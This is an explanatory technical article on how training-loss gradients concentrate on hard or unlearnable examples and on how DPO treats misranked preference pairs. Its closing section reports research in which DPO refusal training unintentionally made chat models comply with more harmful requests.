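# When loss gradients concentrate on examples a model cannot learn from

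## How a training loss decides which examples move the model

A training program teaches a neural network, the kind of model behind image classifiers and chatbots, by feeding it examples. For each example, the program computes a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output was, then adjusts the network's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to reduce the loss slightly. With most common losses, worse mistakes lead to larger adjustments. This is usually sensible, because the network has little left to learn from an example it already gets right.

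A network may be unable to correct some of its mistakes because the label is false, the network is too small, or the loss rewards something other than the intended lesson. Such examples keep producing large gradients, which change parameters that every other example shares. Researchers have blamed this for failures in several methods for making AI systems safer. They are right in some cases but not others, and telling which takes a little mathematics.

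### The gradient of a single example

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its examples, so each example makes a separate contribution, called the per-example gradient. Up to sign and step size, this is the change the example would make to the parameters if it were alone in the batch.

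Take a model that must pick one answer from many, as a language model does when it picks the next token (a word or part of a word). The network gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, works through the derivative, and nearly everything cancels:

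gradient on the logits = predicted probabilities − correct answer

The target is a list with a 1 for the right answer and a 0 for every other answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, the gradient on that answer's logit is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and the gradients on the wrong answers' logits add up to +0.3.

Suppose that in a batch of 100 examples, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 90 of them and 0.01 on the other 10. The gradient on the correct-answer logit has size 0.01 for each of the 90 easy examples and 0.99 for each of the other 10. These sizes add up to 0.9 for the easy examples and 9.9 for the others, so a tenth of the batch supplies about 92% of the summed magnitude. This is gradient concentration across examples. Gradients can also concentrate across directions in parameter space or across token positions within an answer, and it matters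 which of these a study has measured.

The gradient on a logit levels off as the loss grows. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles, but the gradient rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999. Loss is therefore a poor stand-in for gradient among the worst examples. The 92% also depends on the ratio of easy to difficult examples. With 1,000 easy examples for every difficult one, at the same probabilities, the easy ones would supply about 91% of the total.

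An example is usefully called "hard" if the model's loss on it stays high, or its success rate stays low, as training goes on. A low probability on the first pass is not enough to make an example hard.

The gradient also has to travel back from the logits through the network to reach the parameters, and much of it can be lost on the way. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) examined the final layer of language models, which maps a set of features to a vocabulary that is commonly orders of magnitude larger. Any part of the logit gradient that the smaller set of features cannot represent is lost. They found that this part held 95–99% of the gradient's norm (its overall length) in the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They did not sort examples by difficulty, so the result gives no reason to think hard examples lose more than easy ones. But a 92% share of the gradient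 at the logits may be a quite different share at the parameters.

### What a step on one example does to another

Write g_i for the gradient of the loss on example i, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. A training step on example i changes the parameters by −η g_i. If the step is small, the loss on some other example j changes by roughly j's own gradient times that change in the parameters, which is the first term of a Taylor expansion:

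change in loss on j ≈ g_j · (−η g_i) = −η (g_i · g_j)

The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this approximation to trace a model's predictions back to particular training examples. The step lowers the other example's loss when the product is positive and raises it when the product is negative (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a survey of interpretability research). The effect of one example's step on another example's loss is called interference.

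The rule is an approximation, and its error grows with the square of the learning rate. Ren argues that one can ignore the error over one or a few small steps, but concedes that it may matter over a long run.

The inner product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. So a huge gradient on example i has no effect on example j if the two gradients are at right angles. Length still matters, though, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats a warning that estimates of this kind overrate outliers with very large gradients. The angle depends, loosely, on how similarly the network processes the two examples. Ren took one deliberately large step on an image of a handwritten 4. The model's probability for "4" then also rose on an image of a 9, but hardly changed on an image of a 0. Ren and Sutherland (2024)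 apply the same kind of analysis to language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

When j equals i, the change is −η times the squared length of g_i, so a small enough step on an example always lowers that example's own loss unless its gradient is zero. If an example has a large gradient with respect to the parameters but its loss does not fall, either steps on other examples are reversing the decrease or the steps are too large for the approximation to hold.

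Large gradients on hard examples can lead to three quite different outcomes, and the rule tells them apart:

- Probability moves to an unwanted answer. Let j be the same prompt paired with an answer nobody wants. If the inner product is positive, the step makes that answer more likely.
- Other behaviour suffers. Here j is an ordinary example that the model used to handle well, and the inner product is negative.
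- Nothing much changes, because the inner products are close to zero or because steps on different examples undo one another.

### Large gradients that cancel

Cancellation is easiest to see with two copies of the same input, one labelled "yes" and the other "no". The model gives both the same probability p of "yes". With a single logit for "yes", the two gradients on it are p − 1 and p. Training drives p to 0.5, where the gradients are −0.5 and +0.5. Each is fifty times as large as the gradient from an example whose correct label has probability 0.99, but they sum to zero on the logit and on every parameter that affects it. The loss on each copy stays at 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, however long training lasts. A ranking of examples by gradient size would put this pair near the top, but deleting both would not change the summed update.

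Exact opposites are presumably rare in real data, but near-opposites are easy to find. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) tracked the loss on every training image while a standard classifier learned to label small photographs. The images whose loss jumped most in a single step fell into opposed groups, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. Both groups had large gradients, and lowering the loss on one raised it on the other by a similar amount. The paper found the same opposition in text, between passages where a colon precedes "the" and passages where it precedes a line break. Unlike the losses on the identical twins, the losses on these groups did not stay steady. High loss alternated between the opposed groups, with larger swings each time, until the loss on the whole dataset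 spiked. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the examples into groups by eye. Most of their experiments used the entire dataset at every step, unlike ordinary training, but they saw similar patterns with small batches.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, looked for cancellation across the whole of language-model pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and recorded how the loss on each token changed between checkpoints. Their measure of interference is

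D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of |each change|

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if the gains and losses cancel completely. Early in training, the loss curve bends and progress slows abruptly. Around that bend, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so the share of change left after cancellation fell from a half to a twentieth, which cut progress tenfold. The typical size of a token's change also shrank, but only by a factor of 1.5. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning and trace it mainly to gradients that point in opposite directions. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation*, an earlier workshop paper (Mircea et al., 2024), reported complete opposition between components of the gradient when small language models stop improving.

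This is good evidence that opposed gradients are common at scale. After the bend, the first-order rule's predictions also correlated almost perfectly with the actual changes in token loss. Calculating true per-token gradients for every model would have taken too much compute, so Mircea and colleagues used a substitute, which understated the opposition in the models where they could check it. They did not separate tokens by difficulty or learnability, so the study does not show that hard tokens, let alone unlearnable ones, cause the slowdown. Opposed gradients also occur in successful training runs, so finding them in a failed run explains little by itself.

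### Training on preferences, and the weight in DPO

Safety training for language models commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given target answers. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, often with SFT. Adversarial training uses inputs deliberately altered to make the model fail. It is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on altered test inputs falls late in training while training accuracy still rises.

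Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define an implicit reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

r(y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here π is the model in training, also called the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. The constant β controls how far the policy may drift from the reference. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss on a pair and its gradient are

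loss = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )

gradient = −β σ( r(y_l) − r(y_w) ) [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference r(y_w) − r(y_l) is the implicit reward margin. The square bracket gives the direction of the update, up for the preferred answer and down for the rejected one. The factor σ( r(y_l) − r(y_w) ) is a weight on the pair, and it grows as the implicit rewards put the two answers in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues had a reason for wanting it: without the weight, a naive version of the method could make the language model degenerate.

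At the first step the policy equals the reference, so both rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of σ(0) = 0.5. This holds even if the starting model gives the rejected answer a thousand times the probability of the preferred one, because the reward only measures change since the start. Later the weights spread out, so that a pair with a margin of +2 has a weight of 0.12 and a pair at −2 has a weight of 0.88. No pair can reach twice its starting weight, so any concentration the weight produces comes mostly from the weights of other pairs shrinking. The gradient also depends on the length of the bracket, which varies from pair to pair.

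### Why a model may fail to learn an example

An unlearnable example is a hard example on which a given model barely improves under a given training method. The same example may become learnable with a different model or method. Examples are unlearnable for different reasons, which require different fixes.

The simplest case is a wrong label. A large network may eventually memorise that a certain cat is a dog, but this is not useful, and the solution is to fix the label or drop the example. An ambiguous label cannot be fixed this way. If competent people split evenly between two answers, the average loss cannot go below 0.69, and it is sensible to accept that floor. In other cases, the model may have too little capacity to represent the right answer along with everything else it must represent, and a bigger model may be able to learn it. Some examples offer no usable target. In reinforcement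 learning, where the model samples answers and training reinforces the ones that score well, there is nothing to reinforce when every sampled answer to a problem fails.

An objective may also be unable to express what the model is meant to learn. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so it can fall while both answers lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. This drop in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement.

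Gradient descent can fail to teach a model something the model has the capacity to represent, as an experiment by Godey and Artzi shows. They invented a language in which every sentence is one symbol repeated. A transformer, the standard language-model design, can represent this language perfectly, and its weights can be set by hand to bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. They trained a 106-million-parameter transformer on versions of the language with 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Even in the largest version, each symbol came up about 300 times, but the model did not learn it properly at any learning rate they tried.

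The practical test of learnability is whether training helps. *Beyond Solvability* (2026), a paper on choosing tasks for reinforcement learning, bases a score on this idea. The score multiplies the room a task leaves for improvement early in training by the improvement in reward that follows, which counts as zero if rewards stay flat or fall. A task that the model always fails therefore scores zero, even though it leaves plenty of room for improvement. *Beyond Solvability* does not present the product as the best possible formula, but it performed better in the paper's tests than either factor alone.

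### The older view that hard examples deserve more weight

Researchers in computer vision long worried about the opposite problem, that easy examples would dominate training. An object detector checks many regions of each picture, and nearly all of them are background that it classifies easily. Hard-example mining, which goes back at least to face detection in the mid-1990s, trains on the regions the detector gets wrong. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) introduced a method that selects these regions at every training step. From roughly 4,000 candidate regions in two images, the method removes near-duplicates and keeps the 128 with the highest loss. With one of the networks tested, it raised average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors) by 2.4 points over the usual sampling rules.

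Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all the regions and changed the loss instead. If p is the probability on the correct answer,

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 2, the best setting tested, focal loss reduces the loss on an example at p = 0.9 to a hundredth of its cross-entropy value, while an example with p below 0.5 keeps at least a quarter. In the earlier case of 1,000 easy examples to one difficult one, focal loss cuts the easy examples' share of the gradient from about 91% to about 0.3%. The detector scored 36.0 in average precision with focal loss and 32.8 with the best version of hard-example mining tested.

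These gains probably owe a good deal to the setting. When annotators have marked the objects carefully, a region that the detector gets wrong is usually a real object or background that looks like one, and both are worth learning. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to examples with large errors because they may be bad data. In data scraped from the web, large errors often do come from bad data. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* that high-loss examples in such data are often noisy or matter less to the task. They select examples that the model can learn but has not yet learned, and they report faster training and better accuracy on a range of datasets.

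Blaming a failed training run on unlearnable hard examples therefore involves three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the gradient on the hard examples was large. High loss is only weak evidence of this, and a large gradient at the logits does not establish that the parameter gradient was large. The second is that the model could not have learned the examples. Corrected labels, a larger model or a different training method can show that it could, but a loss that stays high under one method leaves the question open. The third is that the gradient on these examples caused the failure. The best test is to remove or downweight them and see whether the failure goes away, using the removal of an equal number of randomly chosen examples as a comparison.

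## Misranked preference pairs that DPO leaves misranked

Models trained with DPO often fail to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. A pair is misranked if the rejected answer gets the higher probability. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. When they ran DPO themselves, it rarely corrected the pairs that the starting model had misranked.

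### How few rankings change

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot replies, using three random seeds per model. During training, they tracked which of 1,000 sampled training pairs the starting model and the current model ranked correctly. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out data). The training loss kept falling mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

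Ranking accuracy did improve substantially long after the validation loss began to rise. So Pythia could fit at least some of these pairs, but only while overfitting.

Answer length affects the 60% figure. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers usually score lower, and preferred answers tend to be longer. On a dataset with several human votes per pair, the DPO-trained model Zephyr 7B ranked 42% of pairs correctly by raw probability and 54% by average probability per token, both close to the 50% expected by chance. The one clear exception was a synthetic dataset, on which the same model reached 95% by the per-token measure.

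### What it takes to flip a pair

Let c be the logarithm of how many times likelier the reference model finds the rejected answer than the preferred one:

c = log [ π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ]

A positive c means that the model starts out with the pair misranked. The DPO loss on the pair then becomes

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) + c ] )

The current model ranks the pair correctly when the inner logarithm is zero or more, which makes the square bracket at least c. The loss falls as the bracket grows. The ranking is therefore correct exactly when

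loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

This is the paper's Theorem 4.1. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693, whatever its c, but the loss at which the ranking flips depends heavily on c. The weight that DPO puts on the pair's gradient equals 1 − e^(−loss), so it has to shrink along the way. With β = 0.1:

| c | Loss at which the ranking flips | Gradient weight at that point | Share of raters who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
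| 1 | 0.644 | 0.48 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |

At c = 50, the pair has lost nearly 99% of its initial weight by the time its ranking would flip. A c of 50 means the rejected answer is e^50 times as likely as the preferred one. Such gaps are ordinary because log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the log-ratio between the two answers had a standard deviation of about 47 across the pairs used with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

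The last column of the table comes from another result in the 2024 paper, which gives the outcome of perfect training. If a share a of all raters would choose the preferred answer, and their choices follow the standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences, the best possible policy satisfies

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] × [ a / (1 − a) ]^(1/β)

This ratio exceeds 1 only when a is greater than σ(βc). At c = 50, perfect DPO would leave the pair misranked unless more than 99.3% of raters agreed with the label. This happens because the objective balances the raters' preferences against the reference model's, which are strong for this pair. Most datasets hide this balance by recording only one verdict per pair. The loss is then the same as if the raters were unanimous, so its gradient always pushes the policy further toward the label, but ever more weakly.

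Chen and colleagues estimate that real models fall 19 to 59 percentage points short of the accuracy that perfect training would give. The true shortfall may be smaller, because they treated a unanimous vote among four raters as odds of about a thousand to one, which is too high.

Yang and colleagues estimate that, with β = 0.1, even the ideal policy would prefer the rejected answer on 45.5% of pairs. This figure is somewhat suspect, because the rewards they used shift the log-ratio by only 0.20 on average, which corresponds to raters choosing the better answer about 50.5% of the time. The reward scores are probably not on the scale that the theory assumes, in which case the 45.5% is little more than the share of pairs that the starting model misranks.

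The theorem's practical importance also depends on β. With β = 0.01, a value Chen and colleagues included in their hyperparameter search, a pair with c = 50 still has a weight of 0.38 when its ranking flips.

### Whether DPO's gradient stresses these pairs

"Misranked" has two meanings in this discussion. Chen and colleagues call a pair misranked when the model currently gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. DPO's gradient instead gives more weight to pairs with a negative implicit reward margin, and no pair has a negative margin at the start of training. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a puzzle that this distinction mostly resolves, which is that DPO is commonly said to emphasise misranked pairs in its gradient and yet fail to correct them.

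Suppose c = 50 and training closes 20 of the 50 units. With β = 0.1, the margin is +2 and the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the rejected answer is still e^30 times as likely as the preferred one. A correctly ranked pair has a weight above 0.5 if its preferred answer has become slightly less likely relative to the rejected one during training. So the common account of DPO's weight is backwards for misranked pairs that are improving.

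The full gradient also depends on how much the two log-probabilities change with the parameters, and they could change more for long answers. None of these studies measured this effect for individual pairs.

Some misranked pairs did acquire large weights, but the model still misranked them. Chen and colleagues print three of the hardest pairs for Pythia, with c between 419 and 458. At the lowest validation loss, the DPO losses on these pairs were 0.95, 2.2 and 3.05, all higher than the initial 0.693. The corresponding weights were 0.61, 0.89 and 0.95, so DPO was weighting these pairs more heavily than at the start, yet the model had moved in the wrong direction on them. A small enough step on a pair lowers that pair's own loss, so interference from steps on other pairs is the likely cause.

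In the most extreme of the three, the preferred answer is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." Length may explain both the misranking and the later deterioration. If training makes tokens slightly less likely on average, the long answer's total log-probability falls far more than the two-word answer's, and the margin turns negative. This is a guess, but it fits what Chen and colleagues observed, that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones.

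*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) contains a toy example of the same kind of interference. A policy with a single parameter θ chooses among three answers, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The second answer is the best, but any change to θ that makes the first more likely makes the second less likely. One dataset had 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and only five for each of the other two pairings. DPO trained on it gave the best answer a probability of 0.21, the lowest of the three. With the same answers and true rewards but ten comparisons for each pairing, DPO gave the best answer a probability of 0.48, the highest of the three.

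Misranked pairs can therefore stay misranked in two ways. For some, the gradient shrinks too much as the model makes progress, before the ranking flips. For others, the gradient stays large but the rest of the data overrides it. Nobody seems to have counted how many pairs fall into each group, and reweighting should affect the two quite differently.

### FocalPO gives them less weight

Liu and colleagues responded by reducing the weight on pairs with negative margins. They adapted focal loss from object detection but reversed its direction. Let p = σ(margin) be the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the labelled preference. DPO's loss is −log p, and FocalPO multiplies it by p^γ:

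FocalPO loss = −p^γ log p

To find the weight on a pair, differentiate with respect to the margin. The slope of p is p(1 − p), so the product rule gives, after a change of sign,

weight = p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p)

DPO's weight is 1 − p. The other two factors in FocalPO's weight are both below 1 when p is below 1, so FocalPO never gives a pair more weight than DPO does at the same margin.

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite choice, multiplying the loss by (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1, as the original focal loss would. The same calculation gives that version a weight of (1 − p)[(1 − p) − p log p]. The three compare as follows:

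| Loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Opposite version, γ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

FocalPO changes DPO less than its description suggests. Liu and colleagues write that it gives the highest weights to pairs with margins close to zero, but at γ = 0.05, which they used throughout, the weight peaks near p = 0.1, where the margin is about −2.2. A pair at p = 0.1 still gets about seven times the weight of a pair at p = 0.9, compared with nine times under DPO.

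FocalPO scored higher than both DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a system's replies to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. (SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a fixed margin.) With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, the win rates were 54.7% for FocalPO, 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO, after a length control that corrects for the judge's bias towards long replies. With Mistral 7B, they were 22.5%, 20.6% and 21.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, FocalPO led DPO by 1.5 points with Llama and 0.7 with Mistral. Leads of this size may be noise, because the 90% confidence intervals that Yang and colleagues give for their own Arena-Hard scores extend one to three points either way.

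The opposite version did worse than DPO, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a model should concentrate on pairs it already orders correctly. But the comparison mostly tests what happens when those pairs get less weight. At p = 0.1 the opposite version raises the weight only from 0.90 to 1.02, while at p = 0.9 it cuts the weight to a fifth. The comparison is also uneven because the opposite version's γ was twenty times FocalPO's.

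Liu and colleagues do not report ranking accuracy after training, so it is unclear whether FocalPO corrects misranked pairs or only gives them less weight. The second is more likely given the algebra. Like DPO, FocalPO gives every pair the same weight at the first step. For a pair with c = 10 and β = 0.1, FocalPO's weight is 0.26 when the ranking flips, against 0.27 for DPO. If FocalPO does correct more rankings, the improvement has to come indirectly, for instance from less interference by pairs that the model was never going to learn.

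### Methods that give them more weight

Later work has also tried the reverse, with some success. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) starts from SimPO and replaces its fixed margin with one that adapts to each pair. The margin is zero when the model separates the two answers better than the batch average, and it grows exponentially as a pair falls below that average. A larger margin increases a pair's gradient, so the pairs the model ranks worst get the largest gradients.

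On pairs like those in training, the base version of Llama 3 8B ranked 64.7% correctly with DPO, 77.3% with AMaPO, and 78.1% with SimPO, which has no adaptive margin. Most of AMaPO's gain over DPO on this model thus came from what it shares with SimPO. Both methods drop the reference model, which removes c from the loss, and both correct for length. Across the four models tested, AMaPO beat SimPO twice on pairs like those in training and lost twice. On unfamiliar kinds of answers, it beat SimPO by five to eight points for the two Mistral models. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the worse style, AMaPO still ranked only about 16% to 25% of pairs correctly.

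AMaPO scored 46.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ahead of SimPO's 44.7% and DPO's 40.3%. Removing parts of the method raised this score. Without the rule that sets the margin to zero on well-ranked pairs, it rose to 48.6%, though the score on a second benchmark fell. With the base model, removing the same rule lowered the AlpacaEval score from 26.3% to 22.3%. These mixed results make it hard to credit concentrating on misranked pairs with a general benefit.

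Yang and colleagues test the effect of the weakening gradient more directly. They made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected answers, then trained it with either DPO or their own method, CPO, which subtracts a margin inside the loss to keep the gradient strong. They tracked the share of pairs on which the model had improved since the start but still preferred the rejected answer. This share rose at first under both methods. It then fell rapidly under CPO, while under DPO many pairs stayed just short of the point where the model would prefer the chosen answer. CPO's length-controlled win rates were 24% to 28%, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO.

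So a stronger training signal can correct pairs that DPO leaves misranked, at least when recent fine-tuning caused the misranking. The model was able to learn these pairs. But the reason for CPO's success is less clear than the theory implies. Its margin is proportional to the reciprocals of the two answers' probabilities. These reciprocals are extremely large for whole answers, so the formula as written would give almost every pair the maximum weight.

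Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, replacing any negative reference log-ratio with zero so that a low loss requires a correct ranking. With β = 0.1, this gives a pair with c = 50 a weight of 0.99 at the start and 0.5 when the ranking flips, which is the emphasis people often attribute to DPO. The length-controlled win rate was 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO. They did not run ordinary DPO with the same judge and starting model, so it is unclear whether this fix improves on DPO.

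Differences in set-up also change scores by much more than most of these gains, so only comparisons within a single paper mean much here. Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference dataset, but they report AlpacaEval 2 scores of 48.2% and 25.1%, respectively.

### When the label is wrong

Some pairs may stay misranked because the model's ranking is right. Chen and colleagues show three pairs that should be easy to flip, with c below 0.5. Two ended with low losses, but the third pair's loss rose to 0.86. In that pair, a user asks for heavy things to put inside a piano, and the preferred reply suggests calling it a "dumpster fire piano". It is not clear that a model should learn this preference.

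*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for every pair during training. Pairs whose labels match the model's ranking, or conflict with it only mildly, keep a reliability of 1 and train as in DPO. As the conflict gets stronger, the method reduces the pair's influence, and in the strongest cases it reverses the label. When Luo and colleagues deliberately flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, their model's win rate did not fall as the share rose, and the model beat DPO trained on the clean labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) also trains in reverse on pairs it classifies as flipped, on the grounds that filtering them out wastes information. Removing the reversal step caused one of the largest performance drops in its tests.

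Having only one annotation per pair limits how well any such method can work. Luo and colleagues prove that, if flipped and correct labels were equally common, even someone who knew the true margin d would misjudge a label with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 12% at a margin of 2. Real methods have to use the model's own margin, which can contradict a label for reasons unrelated to whether the label is correct. The VPN pair ended with a loss of 3.05, which means the model's margin strongly contradicted the label, probably in large part because one answer was much longer than the other.

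### Better rankings and better answers

Chen and colleagues say they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. They sampled 500 responses from Pythia at various points in DPO training and had a GPT-4 judge compare them with the starting model's. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though test loss was still decreasing.

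They then multiplied c in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A factor below 1 makes misranked pairs easier to flip, and a factor of 0 removes the reference model. Again the two measures moved together while the model's parameters stayed near their starting point, and in opposite directions once the parameters were far from it. This is the closest the paper comes to a causal test, and it suggests that correcting more rankings can make a model worse. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

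*Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that, even with perfect labels, DPO can produce a model that ranks every pair in its data correctly but usually gives the worst answer. Suppose there are three possible answers, where A is a little better than B and both are far better than C. The starting model produces only A and B, so C never appears in the preference data. Training can then lower the DPO loss by widening the gap between A and B, while moving most of the probability to C.

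## When preferring one refusal to another makes a model comply

DPO can also move probability to answers outside the training pairs in real language models, and those answers may be harmful. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to train two chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and both then refused far fewer of them. In most of the training pairs, both answers were refusals. As the models learned to prefer one refusal to the other, they became more likely to comply.

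Razin and colleagues coined the term likelihood displacement, which they measure by the fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as rewordings of it. They call it catastrophic if those answers are much worse, such as ones with the opposite meaning. Displacement differs from misranking because a preferred answer that has lost probability often remains more likely than the rejected one.

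DPO has improved many general-purpose chat models, so displacement is probably often harmless there. It is riskier in mathematics, because few answers to a problem are correct, and nearly any answer that gains probability when a correct one loses it is wrong.

### One prompt and one word

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples, long answers, or the SFT stage that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment without most of these factors. Each prompt gives a statement concerning the view that the ends justify the means, and asks whether the model would say it. They first ran one pass of SFT over 1,000 such prompts with one-word answers. If a statement expressed the view, its label was picked at random from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

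They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with a single pair of one-token answers. They did this ten times for each pair, using different prompts, and dropped any run in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
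| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Tokens with a different meaning gained only when the preferred and rejected answers meant similar things.

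Displacement does not require a shortage of capacity, since a model with 8 billion parameters can surely learn one answer to one prompt. It also does not require other examples, long answers or the SFT stage. When Razin and colleagues skipped SFT, the probability of Llama's "Yes" still fell from 0.94 to 0.10. Catastrophic displacement was less consistent without SFT. Only Gemma moved much probability to words with a different meaning, and the probability of OLMo's "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85. Any of these factors may still make displacement worse in ordinary training.

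The figures in the table are the largest falls between any two steps of a run, and the preferred token's probability had often risen steeply beforehand. When "Yes" was the preferred answer, OLMo's probability for it rose by 0.87 on average in the first five steps, then fell back, but after 100 steps it was still 0.18 above where it had started. That hardly counts as displacement under the paper's definition, which compares the model before and after training.

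The "No" and "Never" result also depends on timing. After five steps, OLMo's probability for "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and in half of the eight stable runs "No" was also among the three tokens that had gained most. By step 25, the token that had gained most was " no" with a space in front, a separate token with the same meaning, which had risen by 0.90. So the rise of "Yes" was real but brief, and the near-disappearance of "No" was probably mostly a switch to another spelling. Still, a developer who stopped after five steps would have a model that often answered "Yes", although it had only been trained to say "No" instead of "Never".

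### Where the probability goes

A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Its final layer holds one list of the same length for every token, which is the token's output vector, W. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. When both answers are single tokens, most of the terms in the DPO gradient cancel, and a training step moves the hidden state in the direction

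W(preferred) − W(rejected)

Each token's logit then changes in proportion to the inner product of its own output vector with this difference. The subtraction removes whatever the two output vectors have in common, so the logits that rise most belong to tokens whose output vectors align with what remains. These tokens need not resemble the preferred answer.

A toy example with two-number vectors shows how "Yes" can win. Let the first number stand for disagreement and the second for plainness:

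- "No" = (2, 1)
- "Never" = (3, 0)
- "Yes" = (−2, 1)

"Never" is the stronger denial, so "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which points towards plainness and away from disagreement. The inner product of this difference with each token's vector is −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". Suppose the hidden state starts at (0.5, 1) and training moves it by (−1, 1). With β = 0.1 and the starting model as the reference, the probabilities and the loss change as follows:

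| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "No" | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Probability of "Never" | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| log ("No" / "Never") | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.598 |

The loss falls throughout the move because "No" keeps becoming more likely relative to "Never". Early in the move, the probability of "No" rises slightly, to 0.59, because the probability of "Never" drops so quickly. "Yes" then becomes the most likely answer.

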